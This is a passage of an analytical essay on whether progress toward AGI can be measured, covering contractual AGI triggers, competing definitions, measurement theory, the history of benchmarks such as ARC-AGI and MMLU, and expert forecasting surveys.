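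According to The Information, the $100 billion profit criterion for AGI in OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement was the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, the threshold for AGI would have been $50 billion, with no difference in the technology. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, so AGI was many years away by this measure.

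In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement what test the panel would apply.

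Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI trigger six months later. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, the payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. When Brockman said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, no panel had to meet and the payments did not change.

Microsoft and OpenAI, with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, tried using a profit figure and a panel to determine when AGI had been reached, then settled on dates and a cap instead. This suggests that AGI works badly as a contract term. It is weaker evidence that AGI can't be defined, because the companies may have had ordinary commercial reasons for the change. Microsoft said it made the arrangement more predictable, and the same deal let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud providers.

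### Whether the common definition is clear enough

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks people exaggerate the confusion over how to define AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, he argues that the most prominent definitions largely agree. On his reading, an AGI is more generally capable than skilled people at most cognitive tasks. He compares machines with skilled people because employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random.

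Todd says AGI hasn't arrived by that standard. He was writing before Astra, when the best models were superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. They were still worse than almost everyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also struggled to run a vending machine when someone was trying to scam them, and to learn from more than about a week of experience. Models have improved since, but his conclusion still looks right because agents fail at many ordinary jobs.

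Todd's argument is a good answer to Brockman and Huang. People can disagree about where a beard begins and still agree that a clean-shaven man doesn't have one.

But "not yet" only answers a yes-or-no question. Todd lists four prominent definitions, whose end points range from the performance of the median skilled person on a wide range of tasks to that of people in general on nearly all tasks, so a system that falls short of all four does so by four different amounts. Todd accepts that breadth and skill are both continuous and that any cut-off is partly arbitrary, and he advises people to use more precise terms where they can. His case therefore does not refute Toner's objection to a single distance.

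### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Even an agreed definition wouldn't give us a distance if intelligence doesn't come in measurable amounts. In a 1923 New Republic article on the new intelligence tests, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test". He considered this narrow definition the only starting point for a rigorous discussion. The December 2026 essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, on the blog Notes from the Circus, treats his remark as a concession that psychologists could score the tests but couldn't say what they were scoring.

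The essay relies on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. He argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are composed of smaller ones. Length, unlike nationality, qualifies, because two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Whether intelligence has this structure is a scientific question, and Michell complained that psychologists built tests without first investigating it.

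A scale can use numbers without measuring an amount. The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by hardness, and an IQ score shows only how far a person is from the average. The essay also objects to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extrapolates the trend to AGI. Children pass through these stages in order, but that doesn't make the stages amounts of one thing.

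Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most rigorous attempt to define intelligence as a single number, in 2007. Their measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simple environments count most. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and no principle determines which machine to use.

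The choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a trading game, while agent B earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in the game. If the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the game takes 5, A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.23, and B scores about 0.05. On a machine where the maze takes 5 bits and the game takes 2, the scores are swapped. Converting lengths from inches to centimetres never changes their order. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that, on a suitably chosen machine, even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

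Defenders of such a quantity can point out that rankings from different tests tend to agree. Charles Spearman noticed this among schoolchildren in 1904, and Epoch AI found it among language models. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the agreement doesn't require a common quantity. If reading and arithmetic each help a child learn the other, children who are ahead in one will tend to be ahead in both. The correlations justify using a summary score, but because they fit either explanation, they don't show that the score measures an amount of anything.

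### Temperature before thermodynamics

People measured temperature usefully for more than a century before physicists could define it well. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, showed only that one thing was hotter than another. To add a numerical scale, makers needed fixed points. They tried melting butter and the heat of the human body, among others, before settling on freezing and boiling water.

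Thermometers still gave different readings between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26. Nobody could compare them with the true temperature, because thermometers were the only way to measure it. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer whose readings matched one another most closely, and favoured air thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to develop a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

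The history of thermometry shows that a quantity can exist before anyone has defined it. Capability indexes might be at the thermoscope stage, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as provisional fixed points.

However, temperature had advantages that intelligence seems to lack. Thermometers with different fluids nearly always ranked two objects in the same order. Two objects left in contact also end up at the same temperature, which gave physicists a check that didn't depend on any one fluid. AI measures sometimes rank two models in different orders, as loss and the capability index do with GPT-4.5 and o3, and there is no equivalent of putting two models in contact.

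We remember temperature as a successful attempt to define a quantity, but other attempts failed. In 1718 the chemist Étienne François Geoffroy published a table that ranked substances by their affinity, meaning how readily they combined with others. Claude-Louis Berthollet later showed that the outcome of a reaction could depend on the amounts and conditions, so no single ranking could predict every reaction. Intelligence could turn out to have a single scale, as temperature does, or to lack one, as affinity did.

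Even if AI capability could be measured on a single scale, as temperature can, someone would still have to decide which reading counted as AGI, just as someone has to decide how warm a day must be to count as hot.

### The monkey and the moon

A precise distance can also be useless as a measure of progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards true AI from the start, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

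A monkey that climbs a 30-metre tree reduces its distance to the moon by about one part in 13 million. That distance has a dimension, an end point and a unit, but the monkey can reduce it without making progress towards reaching the moon, because climbing taller trees will never get it there.

Melanie Mitchell restates the point in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists as its first fallacy the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as a first step in an AI revolution. IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as a first step into a new era of computing, and others called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell says that when a machine does something amazing in one area, people often assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI. A later example was the expectation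 that an AI that won an olympiad gold medal would be AGI.

In hindsight, these steps contributed unequally to later AI. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of chess positions, a method that contributed little to today's language models. GPT-3 contributed a great deal, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on a successor to it and developers later turned language models into reasoning models and agents.

Agüera y Arcas explains the difference by arguing that language models train on one narrow task, predicting the next word, that requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete" because a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate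 language from reasoning so cleanly.

His argument convincingly answers the charge that language models are narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but it doesn't show that the same route leads all the way to AGI. The first reasoning model needed a new training method, but OpenAI could apply it to an existing language model, so the earlier work remained useful. Continual learning might also be added to existing models, or it might require a system so different that little of the present work carries over. Benchmark scores could rise equally fast in either case until researchers found out which was true.

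### Whether anything happens at the human level

Some critics accept that machines are becoming more capable but deny that AGI is a special point along the way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property.

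The economic argument for this view is that a technology has large effects only after people adopt it widely. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganize work, and governments have to adapt laws. Electricity and computing took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about danger, distinguishing capability (how well a system can solve specified tasks) from power (its ability to change its surroundings). A model might be able to plan a medical trial, but it can't run one unless people give it patients and permission. They conclude that no level of capability automatically puts machines beyond human control.

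They also argue that every kind of AGI definition fails to identify the point that people care about:

- Definitions based on impact, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, describe the world as much as the system. Nobody can test them in a laboratory.
- Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands, are hard to check.
- Definitions based on behaviour usually come down to benchmarks, which a system can pass without being useful.

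On this view, people can only tell that a system was transformative afterwards.

The Astra launch supports part of this. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that companies would have strong incentives to declare AGI and that a declaration would have no practical implications. Brockman's declaration had few visible implications. But OpenAI had delayed Astra for extra safety testing and restricted its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, because the model reached a different threshold, the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A capability threshold can therefore lead to action if it is specific enough and someone has decided in advance what to do.

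Todd gives a reason to expect larger consequences near the human level. An AI that lacks some human abilities remains a tool that makes people more productive. One that can do almost everything could work independently, which would be more like adding workers than adding tools. It could also do AI research and so speed up its own improvement.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If AI does a share f of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The project goes twice as fast when AI does half of the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The last few percentage points add far more speed than the first few, so steady progress in automation could have sudden effects.

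The same formula also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If 5% of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, deliveries or permits, and AI can't shorten the wait, the project can never go more than 20 times as fast. The disagreement is largely about how much of this waiting is unavoidable, which surely differs between writing software and testing drugs.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about AI research, where self-improvement might produce sudden effects, and they recommend early warning systems for such self-improvement. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes this concession more important. But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to such self-improvement, or the reverse.

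*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. It describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI systems, and argues that such systems would be very hard to distinguish from AGI. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it doesn't undermine the claim that the change would be gradual.

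Both sides recommend more specific thresholds. Toner suggests asking when AI will fully automate AI research, become as adaptable as people, or no longer need people to supply its energy and chips. Todd's list is similar, and he gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029. He thinks this could happen before AI can do most other jobs, so it needs its own forecast.

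Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would go further and drop AGI as a research goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes six obstacles to setting good goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. The paper calls for many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead, and proposes supporting and benefiting human beings as the goal if the field needs a single one.

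Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that sailors steered by the North Star for centuries without knowing how far away it was. A goal can give a direction even if nobody can measure the distance to it. AGI gave a clear direction when all AI was narrow, because almost any increase in generality was progress. The direction is less clear now, because a company would need to work on different things to build Chollet's efficient learner, OpenAI's economically valuable worker or Hassabis's complete human mind.

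## What became of tests once machines passed them

Machines have passed several tests that people once expected to require general intelligence. If any of these tests had measured the distance to AGI, passing it would have meant that AGI had arrived. Each time, most researchers decided that it hadn't and turned to harder tests.

### Chess and the AI effect

Good chess players plan ahead, learn from experience and judge positions they have never seen before, so a machine seemed likely to need these abilities too. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

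Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, but it couldn't even play draughts. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but had since realized that it didn't.

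The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This happened to reading printed text and recognizing speech, as it did to chess. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the effect as a recurring pattern in AI research, and a saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to call it just computation.

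People were right to change their minds about chess as a test of intelligence, although some writers treat the AI effect as a bias that keeps a special place for human beings. A person can't search millions of positions, so a strong human player has to rely on abilities that are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue could search them and didn't need those abilities, as anyone could confirm by giving it a different task.

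The AI effect makes it impossible to measure progress towards AGI. If people drop each task from the definition of AGI as soon as a machine can do it, only tasks that machines can't do remain, so measured progress stays at 0% whatever AI achieves.

### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, but many people came to treat fooling 30% of interrogators as the pass mark.

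In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because it had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. The chatbot pretended to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better test in 2025. They recruited 284 students and online workers. In each round, an interrogator chatted for five minutes with another participant and an AI system at the same time, then chose the one that seemed human. A perfect imitator would be chosen in half the rounds.

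Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA (23%), a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements into questions.

Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 and Llama to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its rounds, which is a pass if the threshold is 30% but not if it is 50%.

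Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was an AGI. Many interrogators made small talk, which a system can handle without planning a project or learning a new skill. Defenders of the Turing test can rightly reply that five minutes with a student is a weak version of it, and that an expert with a whole day could probe much more deeply. But this also means that the test has no fixed difficulty, and so no fixed end point.

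### MMLU and the 93% ceiling

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), published in 2020, is a multiple-choice test on subjects from astronomy to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023.

Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest,

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

This formula estimates knowledge at about 25% of the answers for GPT-3 and about 82% for GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is more than three times as large, although its score was only about twice as high.

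The top of the scale is misleading too. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and Lee concludes that a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, almost 10 points below a perfect score but only about 3 below the practical ceiling. Leading models had scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could have been noise. AI companies then stopped reporting the score.

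Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, co-wrote a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in early 2025. The best score on it was 13.4% at first and 44.7% by April 2026. Models with nearly full marks on MMLU at first scored near the bottom of the scale on Humanity's Last Exam, although both ask academic questions.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles in 2019 to make memorized answers useless. Each puzzle usually shows about three grids before and after a change, such as removing everything except the largest shape. The test-taker then has two attempts to make the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. The puzzles assume only ideas that children typically grasp before the age of four, such as what an object is (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

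ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the tests. It says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between present AI and AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It therefore looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the gap "definitionally a moving target", so ARC Prize expects to need new versions as AI improves.

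Progress on the first version of ARC-AGI was slow. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winning program of a 2020 competition scored 20%, and by early 2024 the best score had risen only to about 34%, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes o3 as able to adapt to new tasks, an ability earlier GPT models had never shown.

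The second version, from March 2025, kept the format but used rules that required more steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for language models without reasoning and single-digit percentages for reasoning systems.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
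| December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% or 87.5% | – |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | – | 3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | 9.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| – | People | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 60% (average) |

The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the GPT-5 scores come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average human score on the second version. ARC Prize's policy is to test models on these two versions without a harness or tools.

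### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short video games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players get no explanation of the rules or the goal, so they have to work out both by exploring and then apply what they learn in later levels.

The score depends on how few actions a system needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system needs a,

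level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15 for the first level, 2/15 for the second and so on up to 5/15. A model that completes the first two levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25% on each, which gives 25% × 3/15, or 5%, for the game. Without the penalty for extra actions, it would score 20%. A score near zero can therefore hide some partial success.

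At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, so it doesn't describe a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) were successful. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

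The LessWrong user momom2 argues in *momom2's Shortform* that this method guarantees a high score for humans, because the baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't lower it. The criticism is fair for the headline comparison, but some people did finish every game, while the models made almost no progress.

In April 2026, ARC Prize made the baseline easier to match by moving it from the second-best player on each level to the median player who completed it. Under the new rule, the April version of the paper gives the best score at launch as 0.50%. A month later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two newer models. The models often noticed what a key did but not what it was for, or mistook a game for Tetris or Frogger. Opus 4.7 completed one level with a wrong theory of the controls, then kept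 the theory and failed the next level.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | None, only a shared prompt |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own settings |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
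| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's results page doesn't name the harness used for November's 100%, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it was the Provider Adapter. The same page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and one Gemini 4 model at 99.1%, also without naming the harness.

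In the September result, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter and used about half as many actions on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, a skill the models in May had lacked.

Efficiency can be measured in cost as well as actions, and on cost people were still well ahead. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus a small bonus for finishing.

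### Five ways a score can mislead

These histories show five ways a benchmark can give a wrong impression of progress: ceilings and faulty items, questions that were leaked or used in training, narrow solutions, dependence on the harness, and replacement by a harder test.

MMLU is the clearest case of a ceiling, but ARC-AGI-1 now has one too and can no longer separate the leading models. Ten of the entries ARC Prize has listed since June 2026 scored exactly 98.5%. These models may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, perhaps because the puzzles are ambiguous.

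The private puzzles of ARC-AGI were supposed to prevent models from training on the questions, but Chollet and colleagues believe that training has still raised scores on the first two versions. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, which suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data. A developer doesn't need the private puzzles to gain an advantage, because a model can generate and solve millions of similar ones for practice. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether anyone did this on purpose, or how much it helped.

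The early version of o3 had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed. In its original report, ARC Prize said it hadn't tested a version without this training, so nobody could tell how much the training contributed to the 87.5% score.

ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, and the paper describes the private games as much harder. ARC Prize's current testing policy instead describes the public games as harder. Even the designers seem to have had trouble judging how hard their games would be.

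Like chess with Deep Blue, ARC-AGI-1 has attracted narrow solutions. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles, compared with GPT-5's 65.7% on the private ones, which ARC Prize considers harder. GPT-5 can also write programs and summarize contracts, while the small model can only do grid puzzles. The small model's score falls to about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format.

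A general system and one that can do nothing else can get the same ARC-AGI-1 score. The score is evidence of general ability only if the system wasn't built for the test, which researchers have to establish separately.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built around other public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The model played the first game well once people supplied a suitable strategy, but the strategy didn't carry over to the second.

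The harness can also change which model scores higher. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead with 38.3%. The official setup had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In response, Chollet ruled out any harness made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use.

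This rule is sensible, but it leaves Astra with two official scores that are 37 points apart. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should pass with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But the human players remembered their thinking from the previous move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they had. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. Its scores with the Standard harness probably depended in large part on how well it took notes.

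Replacing a test with a harder one creates a different problem. In December 2024, the best score on the newest version of ARC-AGI was 87.5%, which left a gap of 12.5 points. Three months later, the newest version was ARC-AGI-2, and the gap was more than 90 points. The gap widened again when ARC-AGI-3 came out. By this measure, AI moved away from AGI twice, although no model had become worse. METR designed its time horizons to avoid such resets, but it has also had to add harder tasks as its old ones became insufficient.

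The time each version lasted may be more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a system scored above 85%, ARC-AGI-2 less than 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months, if we accept the Provider Adapter. Chollet proposed in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If systems keep passing new tests of this kind sooner, designers may be running out of such tasks.

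Three versions are too few to establish a trend, though, and a test's lifetime also depends on how hard companies try to pass it. ARC-AGI-1 was obscure for years, but by the end of 2025 all four leading American laboratories were reporting ARC-AGI scores. Someone might also design a new kind of task that machines take a decade to pass.

### Moving the goalposts

People who believe AI is close to human intelligence often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. A sceptic names a test that machines can't pass, a machine passes it, and the sceptic says the test never mattered and names another. Someone who does this every time holds a belief that no evidence could change.

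Sceptics answer that they are correcting bad proxies. Chess, small talk and multiple-choice exams were chosen as proxies for general intelligence because they were easy to judge. When a machine passes a test but still can't do the other things people expected of a machine that could pass it, the test was a poor proxy, and it would be a mistake to keep relying on it.

Either side can be right, depending on why the sceptic revises the test. Suppose we believe beforehand that a generally intelligent system would have a 95% chance of passing a test, and any other system a 20% chance. By Bayes' theorem, a pass should multiply the odds that a system is generally intelligent by 0.95/0.20, or about 5, and a failure should divide them by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A test that is easy for people is therefore better at ruling out general intelligence than at confirming it.

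A sceptic who raises the 20% to 95% after a machine passes makes the pass worthless as evidence, since the likelihood ratio becomes 0.95/0.95, or 1. The change is legitimate if there is independent evidence for it. Deep Blue's design was such evidence, because it showed how a machine could win at chess without being good at anything else. If the only reason for the change is that a machine passed, the sceptic is protecting a belief.

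ARC Prize said in advance that passing its tests wouldn't equate to achieving AGI. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI in December 2024, the organization repeated the point and wrote that it had made it dozens of times that year. One of the developers of ARC-AGI-3, the third version, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the benchmark wouldn't mean AGI. That piece was published when no leading model had reached 1%. So when ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI in September, it was repeating its earlier position.

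But ARC Prize had also made bolder statements. *ARC-AGI-3*, its web page from before the launch, says that we can declare AGI when an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans, and presents the benchmark as the first to measure human-like intelligence in AI. ARC Prize then reported that Astra had surpassed human efficiency on that benchmark, and added that the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. These statements are consistent if "learning efficiency" covers everything that people can learn, but a reader of the earlier page could reasonably feel that the standard for AGI had changed.

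Stating a test's limits in advance isn't enough, because a sceptic could announce today that no test will ever count. It also matters whether a pass changes the sceptic's mind about anything. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even on games the machines could finish, and it acknowledged that Astra had proved this wrong. Chollet revised his view of language models after o3. Both used the benchmark to update their views of particular abilities, which is a reasonable way to use a test that can't settle whether AGI has arrived.

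ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations. Most people can't do AI research or make scientific discoveries, so these tests might not be easy for ordinary people. A machine that failed them might still be able to do everything most people can, in which case its failure would be weak evidence that it fell short of AGI defined as human-level ability.

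## How forecasts of milestones and of AGI have turned out

To say that AGI is "two years away" is to give a distance in time, and people have made such forecasts for more than sixty years. If anyone can judge how far away AGI is, old forecasts should show it. Forecasts of AGI need to be judged separately from forecasts of particular milestones, such as a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, because the two have mostly been wrong in opposite directions.

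### Predictions of AGI before 2015

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had co-written one of the first chess programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines could not do this by 1985 and still cannot.

Simon's confidence wasn't typical. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. Most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That meant 2022 or later, so their forecasts have held up much better than Simon's. People quote Simon's prediction rather than the poll, even though the poll covered about ten times as many people as the known individual predictions from before 1980.

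*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. Such a date is close enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. If people say "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 2000, their forecasts imply that thirty years of research brought AGI no closer.

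Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. Their study therefore does not show whether expertise helps.

The answer also depends on which experts reply. In a survey Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and might be inclined to think AGI is near. In Walsh's own survey, the medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

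### What AI researchers say

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues tried to reach ordinary researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and about a fifth replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on two later rounds of the survey, in 2022 and 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

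Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions include physical work, so they set a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
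|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates for occupations are 69 to 104 years later than those for tasks, which makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, or very nearly every one. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. One possibility is that respondents who were asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, and this may have brought to mind obstacles that people don't think of when asked about "every task".

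Smaller changes of wording matter too. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents asked to name a year gave a 50% chance of machines mastering all tasks within 40 years, while those asked for the probability 40 years ahead gave only 30%. In 2023, the same difference in wording produced answers of 17 and 34 years. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to master all tasks in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74.

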